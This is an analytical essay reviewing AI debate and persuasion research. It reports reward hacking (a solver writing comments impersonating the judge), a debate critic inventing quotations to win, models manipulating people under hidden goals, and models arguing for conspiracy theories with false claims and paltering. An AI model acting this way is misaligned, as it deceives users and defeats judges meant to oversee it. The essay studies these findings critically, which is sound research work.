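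It isn't clear how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts with verifiable answers. They describe this as the first full test of the protocol. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they report that the incentives still went wrong.

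### Early experiments with language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about short stories that the debaters had read but the judges had not. LLM judges chose the right one of two answers 48% of the time without a debate and 76% of the time after reading one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%. The judges did better when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

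Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The judge could therefore tell real quotations from invented ones, though a debater could still choose a misleading passage. This verification is probably one reason the results were so good, and it limits what they show about debates without a text to check.

Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Their judges generally did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when the debaters had no text to quote that was hidden from the judges, the judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

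Both experiments used existing models as debaters, without training them to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win debates against itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They report the first case in which such training improved the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

Accuracy was the main measure in all of this work. It rises when the honest side wins more often, whether the dishonest side has stopped misrepresenting its opponent or is still doing so and losing.

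### Human judges and current models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude defended opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Neither side had a hidden text.

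By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, their accuracy didn't improve. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that debate can correct human judges' mistaken beliefs. But the judges still chose the false statement about 42% of the time, and the accuracy figures can't show why. Some may have kept their original belief, while others may have fallen for a distortion or found the false case better argued. The study also measured confidence and changes of belief, but these can't separate the explanations either. That would require labeling the transcripts and comparing the debates that misled judges with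 those that didn't.

The design also forced one debater to defend a false answer. In the original proposal, both debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. Assigning sides is a useful way to test whether judges can resist a dishonest debater, but debaters would probably argue for something false less often if they could choose.

### A critic trained to win

The clearest evidence of these tactics comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. In the debate version, the model played both a solver that wrote a solution and a critic that argued against it. A weaker Gemini model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The critic won whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if it was right.

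For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic. It soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, it wrote comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic approving them. About 90% of its solutions contained such an impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Researchers have rarely measured how often a model uses a tactic to influence a judge, though this solver was trained without a debate.

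Training with a critic stopped the solver from doing this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas the solver without a critic got worse.

The critic's behavior was less encouraging. The usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because confirming a correct solution meant losing. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

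The researchers then made the judge much weaker by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic now routinely invented direct quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. Attacking an invented quotation is a straw man, and the 2024 experiment used verified quotations to prevent such inventions. A simple program that compared each quotation with the solver's text could probably have caught many of them.

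When the researchers let the solver reply, it also used capitals, bold type and accusatory language about the critic. This comes close to a personal attack, although Kenton and colleagues don't classify it as one. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and made better decisions. The solver's answers became nearly as accurate as when it trained with the stronger judge and couldn't reply.

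A reply made no difference with the stronger judge, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found no benefit from rebuttals in debates where the critic could agree with the solution. A reply may be most useful when the critic makes things up and the judge can't tell.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long ones. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which the solver's answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

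These observations come from a partly automated reading of transcripts. They establish that the critic learned to misrepresent things when this worked on the judge, but the researchers don't report how often it used these tactics. They also show that a model's answers can improve while its arguments become less honest. This may be acceptable to a developer who only wants correct solutions, but it would be a serious problem if people had to rely on the model's criticisms or if the model argued the same way with users.

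### Winning over an audience that can't check

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou studied models that compete for an audience's approval rather than a judge's verdict on the truth. They trained small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers who chose between competing messages, and the training favoured the kind of message they chose. El and Zou then used a language model to check the messages for misrepresentation and other harmful content.

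| Setting | Gain in success | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation; 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation; 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped acting as an honest broker. The 188.6% figure is a relative increase, so it could reflect a rise from 1 misleading post in 100 to about 3 in 100. The researchers counted false or harmful content, not straw men or evasive replies. Simulated audiences may also be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

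The result is good evidence that competition alone doesn't make models honest. It doesn't show that debate would fail with a competent judge, because the audience couldn't check the claims and the competitors couldn't answer each other. For example, a seller couldn't point out that a rival had invented a product feature. Irving and colleagues' claim is about a game in which an opponent tries to refute lies and the judge takes the refutations seriously.

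It does suggest what to expect when the judge is incompetent, since a judge who can't recognise a good refutation is in much the same position as a customer who never hears one. Researchers could test this by repeating the sales experiment with an added round in which each seller may challenge the other's claims. If misrepresentation still rose during training, they could give customers better access to the facts and measure how much checking it takes before lying stops helping the sellers.

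## Does using the tactics change people's minds?

Conversations with AI can change people's minds, but there is little evidence that the listed tactics cause the change. When researchers at Google DeepMind told a model to use such tactics in political conversations, it used them more than three times as often but did not persuade significantly more people. Other experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by making a large number of factual claims, some of them false.

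### What DeepMind's participants did

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. About a third of the participants read one-sided cards, about a third talked with Gemini 3 Pro while it pursued a covert goal, and the rest talked with it while it did so and was also told to use manipulative cues.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed a proposal, such as reforming India's farm subsidies, and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaigning charity. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, typically a stronger one with more side effects and a gentler one, and could swap their bonus for a trial.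 The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, but participants believed they were giving up real money.

A participant who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as having "changed sides" if they crossed the midpoint of the 100-point scale. Any other participant counted as having "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

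| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Cues ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
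| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: strengthened view | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Telling the AI to use manipulative cues raised the share of its policy replies that contained one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the results for the two AI groups were nearly the same, with no significant differences between them. People in both groups changed sides, strengthened their views and signed petitions more often than people who read cards. Donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

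This doesn't prove that the cues have no effect. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that telling the AI to use them could have changed the share of people who switched sides by between about -3 and +9 percentage points. The instruction also added few cues. In a conversation with five replies, about 1.5 replies contained a cue instead of 0.4. The experiment therefore mostly measured the effect of adding one more manipulative reply to a conversation that was already one-sided.

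Telling the model to use manipulative cues did make a difference in some of the other experiments. In finance, 49% of people strengthened their view when the model was told to use the cues, significantly more than the 42% who did when it had only a covert goal. In health, 55% changed sides when the model had these instructions, more than with either the covert goal alone or the cards. The model with only a covert goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement.

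Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their LLM judge only on that subject. We therefore don't know how many more cues the finance and health participants saw when the researchers told the model to use them, so we can't conclude that the cues work on money and health but not on politics. The instructions may also have differed in more than tactics, since the covert-goal version told the model not to deceive anyone.

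The health result may be due more to the model's weak performance without orders to use cues than to the strength of the cues. Participants found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, and they rated its knowledge lowest when it had only the covert goal (2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32 when it was told to use cues). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have kept the model close to its script. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

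The results varied by country too. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to commit to an action even though fewer of them strengthened their views, which measuring beliefs alone would not have shown.

### Why the correlations don't show which cues work

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between particular cues and changes of mind in the policy conversations. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed more where it maligned a group of outsiders, or cast doubt on information from other people and institutions. (The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.)

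The researchers randomized which instruction the model received, but not when it used each cue, which may have depended on how the conversation was going. For example, the model might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is refusing to change their mind. The results therefore don't show that guilt puts people off or that maligning wins them over.

Suppose that 60% of open-minded participants and 10% of stubborn ones change their minds, whether or not the model appeals to guilt, but that the model uses guilt much more often on the stubborn ones. Appeals to guilt would then seem to make people less likely to change their minds, even though they had no effect.

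| Participants | Heard a guilt appeal | Changed their minds | Heard none | Changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 open-minded | 10 | 6 | 90 | 54 |
| 100 stubborn | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| All 200 | 60 | 11 (18%) | 140 | 59 (42%) |

The appeal has no effect on anyone in this example, yet people who hear it are less than half as likely to change their minds. The debate topic could also create a false link between a tactic and persuasion. For example, maligning is easier when a policy has an obvious villain, and people may happen to be easier to persuade about that policy.

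The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they examined either. If they tested eight cues against four outcomes, one or two of the 32 correlations would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They left out the rarest cues, so they may have tested fewer than 32. They present the analysis as exploratory, which is fair. To find out whether appeals to guilt change people's minds, they would have to assign those appeals at random. For instance, the model could appeal to guilt in its third reply to a randomly chosen half of the participants, whatever they had said.

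### A hidden goal may be enough

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to conclude from the policy results that manipulation by AI is mostly ineffective. They asked 233 people to imagine making a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful trackers included one that buyers could only pre-order from its supplier's website and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

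Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. A neutral version of the model tried to help them. A second version had a hidden goal. It earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

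| Version of the model | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Giving the model a hidden goal made a large difference, but adding the list of tactics did not increase it. The DeepMind policy results were similar in that a model with a goal did about as well without being told how to manipulate.

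Neither study shows that the tactics are useless, though. Sabour and colleagues told both manipulative versions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so the version without the list may have found many of the same tactics on its own. The published breakdown of tactics covers only the version with the list. In conversations about purchases, 23.1% of its replies used diversion, the listed tactic closest to an evasive reply. In those about emotional problems, it mostly tried to make people feel good, and only 5.1% of its replies used a guilt trip.

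The list may even have made the model's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants who talked with the version that had the list mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked with the version that had only a goal. Still, more than three quarters of the people in each manipulated group described the assistant as helpful.

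The size of the effect warrants caution because the products were imaginary, nobody lost money, and the comparison was with a model that gave good advice. For purchases, 31.7% of people who talked with the neutral version switched to the best option, so part of the gap between the groups comes from the neutral version's help. But participants who trusted the manipulative versions often came to prefer something that was bad for them, which is closer to what people fear from AI than a change of opinion about farm subsidies.

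### Facts in bulk

If orders to manipulate add so little, something else in the conversations must be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science*) provides the best evidence on what it is. The researchers had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, they randomly gave the model one of eight strategies. These included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and "deep canvassing", a method campaigners use in long doorstep conversations. The simplest instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

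Providing facts and evidence was the most successful strategy. It moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point on average.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims also changed more minds, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Across all the randomised conditions, including different models and types of training, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

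Persuading someone with facts is rational persuasion only if the facts are right. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The models may have run out of good evidence and kept making claims without it.

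The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it used the ordinary information strategy. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More convincingly, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

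Experiments on elections support the same conclusion. Besides their experiment on the 2024 American presidential race, Lin and colleagues ran experiments in Canada and Poland, which they published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the models persuaded voters effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

### Why AI beat champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On British policy questions, the AI changed people's opinions more than any of the human groups did.

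| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, these debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

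The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it can fit more checkable claims into a conversation. The limit they placed on the AI cut its average from about 37 claims to 12. People who talked with the slower AI rated it lower, mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

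One result seems to count against this explanation, because the coached debaters made 54% more claims than before and still did not improve significantly. But the researchers found that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that it is the proportional increase that matters. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points for the AI. At the same rate, the debaters' increase should have been worth only

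$$4.2\times\frac{\ln 1.54}{\ln(37/12)}\approx 1.6\text{ points},$$

which is well within the margin of error around the 1.0 point they gained. The coaching result is therefore compatible with the explanation. A bigger problem is that the limit changed the AI's speed, the length of its replies and the number of claims all at once. An experiment that slowed the AI down but let it write long replies would help separate them.

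It is hard to say whether this kind of persuasion is manipulative. A person who hears 37 true and relevant claims has plenty of reasons to weigh, but the researchers acknowledge that long, instant replies may leave little opportunity to think of objections. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims made them feel as well informed as accurate ones did.

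In another test, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company each try to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, so Claude again persuaded people mainly by giving them information.

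### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

On most policy questions, both sides have plenty of true facts to cite. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how well AI can argue for something false, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, usually with permission to lie. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories to be false.

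| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | -12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | -11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 | 88.6% |

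On average, the model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In one conversation with standard GPT-4o, a participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%. In the first experiment, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory than when it was debunking one. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

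Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds without significantly weakening its arguments against them. Part of the reason is that the model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead as it presented the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o.

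A model can therefore mislead people without saying anything false. It can pick out suspicious details, leave out the innocent explanation and arrange true statements to suggest a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Paltering would meet the definition of manipulation as misrepresenting information, but a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find nothing false.

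The drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points suggests that false claims help a model persuade, whereas the British experiments on policy found little sign of this. This may be because a model arguing for a new tax can replace a false claim with a true one, while a model arguing that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals has little true evidence to use. Even on conspiracy theories, models that made more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive, although the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

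GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered people's belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Someone misled in ordinary life would rarely get such a thorough correction straight afterwards.

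In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Talking with a model that argued against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Talking with a model that argued for the theory never raised that share by more than 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, so measuring changes in belief may overstate how far a false idea would spread.

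### From the laboratory to the world

Researchers disagree about how much these findings matter outside an experiment. Most of the doubts are about whether people would give such conversations enough attention. Conversations in the study with the debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were taking a paid survey. Few people would talk to a political campaign for that long. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people best may also be the ones people are least willing to have.

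On the other hand, participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so these chatbots already have their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with the debaters, researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after their conversations, people who had talked with the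 AI fundraiser gave no more of a new £1 bonus than those who had talked with a canvasser, and neither group gave detectably more than people who had heard no appeal.

Both sides of the dispute can cite these figures. An effect that shrinks by 85% will not decide many elections unless the conversation takes place shortly before the vote. But an effect that is still measurable after several months can't be explained only by participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which matters a great deal for chatbots that people use every day.

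The total effect on a population depends on how many people have the conversation and how far it moves each of them. Suppose the lasting effect is 1.9 points. If a campaign persuades 1% of voters to chat with its AI, average opinion among all voters moves by about 0.02 points, which is negligible. If half of all voters regularly consult an assistant that favors the same side, average opinion moves by almost a full point, which could decide a close vote. The second case is more worrying, but it depends on a developer giving its assistant a political goal and on voters not hearing the opposite from a rival assistant.

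The effect of AI persuasion also depends on what it would replace. If people talk to a chatbot instead of reading misleading leaflets, they could end up better informed even though the chatbot is trying to persuade them. If every campaign has the same technology, much of its effect may cancel out. However, a company that supplies the models could still favour one side by deciding what the models will argue for.

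These experiments can't resolve the dispute, because the researchers arranged the conversations themselves. A field experiment could come closer if researchers picked voters at random, offered them a conversation with a clearly identified AI system, and surveyed everyone a few months later, including those who ignored the offer. If they surveyed only the people who accepted, they would learn how persuasive the AI is to people who like talking to it, but not how much it changes public opinion.

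## What does a list of tactics fail to catch?

A list of tactics fails to catch manipulation that doesn't show in the wording of a single message. A model may treat two political sides unequally even though each reply is defensible. An account may post fair arguments under a false identity. Readers can't tell from a model's words alone whether training rewarded it for misleading people. A model trained to avoid the listed tactics may also learn others. There is good evidence that some models treat political sides unequally and that some learn to mislead, but much less that training against a list pushes models towards tactics that aren't on it.

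### Replies that look fair until someone compares them

Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 the same critical question about Christianity and about Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity that covered abuse scandals, colonialism and sexual shame, and blamed the religion's teachings and institutions. When asked about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", criticized particular laws and extremist movements, and stressed that Muslims' beliefs vary widely.

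Each reply is defensible on its own. A model can reasonably criticise a religion when a user asks, and can reasonably distinguish the religion from its extremists. The problem is that the model made this distinction much more carefully for one religion than for the other. A user who saw only one reply would have little to object to, and someone labelling it for straw men or personal attacks might find none.

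Much of this bias comes from choosing among true facts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Comparing two replies at least shows whether the selection follows a pattern.

The researchers' test uses 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe every subject as good, bad, right and wrong, using five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of replies per model. GPT-5.5 then judged the tone of each pair and the helpfulness of each reply. The researchers averaged these judgements and converted them to percentages.

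| Model | Symmetry of tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The judge could rate a pair as slightly biased, which apparently earns half marks, so a model with slight bias in every pair would score 50% for tone. A tone score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the pairs were free of bias.

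The second score, which Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency", is better read as a measure of how fully a model does what the user asked. It doesn't measure consistency, because the judge scores each reply separately. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, and so would a model that half-helped both.

The researchers need this score because a model can sound even-handed by saying very little. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, scored 48.6% for tone, higher than any of the newer models in the table except the specially trained one, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its own chat product, its tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

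### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half were requests to say how good or bad some political position was, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewarded Qwen for doing so directly. The other half were neutral requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

To judge the neutral replies, the researchers had Gemini write two versions of each answer, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist. Both versions had to appear neutral and avoid incorrect claims. Gemini then placed the trained model's reply on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing version) to 5 (like the right-wing version). The reward was highest at 3, and the researchers multiplied it by a score for helpfulness.

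| Reply to a neutral question | Points for balance | Points for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and useful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but useful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but avoids saying anything | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavily slanted but useful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken or useless | Any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores keeps the model from scoring high with vague replies. Adding them would have given a vague but balanced reply 5 points, the same as a slightly slanted but useful one.

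Training raised the model's tone score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Part of the helpfulness gain may come from overlap between training and testing, because one of the five test wordings nearly matched the training wording. But helpfulness also rose from 57.2% to 96.1% when the prompt asked the model to argue for a position. Training also raised the model's score from 82% to 98% on a separate Anthropic test of whether a model treats opposing requests alike.

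The trained model also had the best tone score when Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the replies, though DeepSeek gave it only 45.2%. Phan and colleagues say that the models ranked the same under all four judges, but among the six other large models that all four scored, GPT-5.5 came third for tone when it was the judge and last when Gemini was. The test is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence about which company's model is fairest.

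The wording of the request also has a large effect on scores. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for tone when the prompt asked it to argue for a position, but 18.0% when the prompt began "Tell me how". A developer who tested only one wording could reach very different conclusions about the model depending on which one they chose.

These results count only against applying a list to one reply at a time. The judge compared the replies using the researchers' list of 38 techniques, which includes double standards. The list also makes the result more useful to a developer, who can more easily see what to change from "your model blames institutions for one religion's faults and extremists for the other's" than from "your model is biased."

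### Is symmetry the right standard?

Equal treatment is the wrong standard when it requires a model to describe unequal evidence as equal. Suppose ten good studies have examined lower speed limits near schools, and nine found fewer injuries while one found no change. A model can accurately cite nine studies when a user asks for evidence that lower limits are good. It can cite only one for a user who wants evidence that they are bad, and it should probably mention the other nine.

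A judge looking for asymmetry might mark the pair as biased because the model gave one side more evidence and the other side more caveats. To get a perfect score, the model would have to leave out most of the evidence in one reply or the caveat in the other. Phan and colleagues' own list includes this mistake as "false balance", giving equal weight to unequal arguments.

Symmetry can mean applying the same standard of proof to both sides, which is a good rule for almost any topic. It can also mean reaching equally favourable conclusions about both sides, which is only appropriate when the evidence is fairly even or the disagreement is mainly about values. A judge can't tell which kind of asymmetry it has found unless it knows the evidence.

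The 50 pairs vary in how much reason there is to treat the two sides differently. A comparison of the philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick is largely about values, so there is little reason for a model's answer to be warmer about one than the other. But the test also pairs veganism with the carnivore diet, and an answer about the evidence on those diets has to address nutrition. Some of the people in the pairs may also differ in how much they have done that deserves criticism.

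Phan and colleagues reply that their training affects only the disputed ground between left- and right-wing framings and leaves established consensus alone. This is partly convincing, because both slanted versions had to avoid false claims, so a reply halfway between them is unlikely to contain anything false. But it could still mislead readers about how strong the evidence is. The researchers acknowledge a related problem with policy preferences, where the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily what most people would agree on.

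To check this, experts could rate how lopsided the evidence is for each pair before anyone tests a model. If models lost most of their points on lopsided pairs, the test would be penalising accuracy as well as bias. If they lost just as many on pairs that are mainly about values, it would be much harder to attribute the lost points to accuracy rather than bias.

Under Phan and colleagues' measure of helpfulness, the judge must count a reply as more persuasive if it uses emotional appeals, including appeals to fear, but DeepMind's list includes exaggerated fears as a sign of manipulation. A model could therefore become more helpful by the first measure while using more of the manipulative cues on DeepMind's list. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the user asked for a one-sided argument, but it is another reason not to treat either score as a general measure of manipulation.

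### A fair argument from an invented person

In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum Change My View announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there. According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content, and its users had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

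The university told the moderators that it had investigated and given the lead researcher a formal warning. It also said the project had produced important insights and the risk of harm was minimal. After a public outcry, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish their results. As a result, no published comparison shows how much the invented identities helped to persuade anyone.

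The case matters here because the deception was about who was speaking. Suppose an account writes, "I've been a nurse in A&E for twelve years, and most of the injured cyclists I treat were hit by cars. That's why I support closing the High Street on Saturdays." The comment answers the question, attacks nobody and doesn't distort anyone's view. It is useful testimony if a nurse wrote it, but if a language model did, the nurse and the cyclists are made up.

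Both comments use the same words, so anyone who labels only the text has to give them the same label. A list of tactics can even lead a labeller to mark another user's reply, "I don't believe you're a nurse", as a personal attack, although the argument being challenged rests entirely on the speaker's word.

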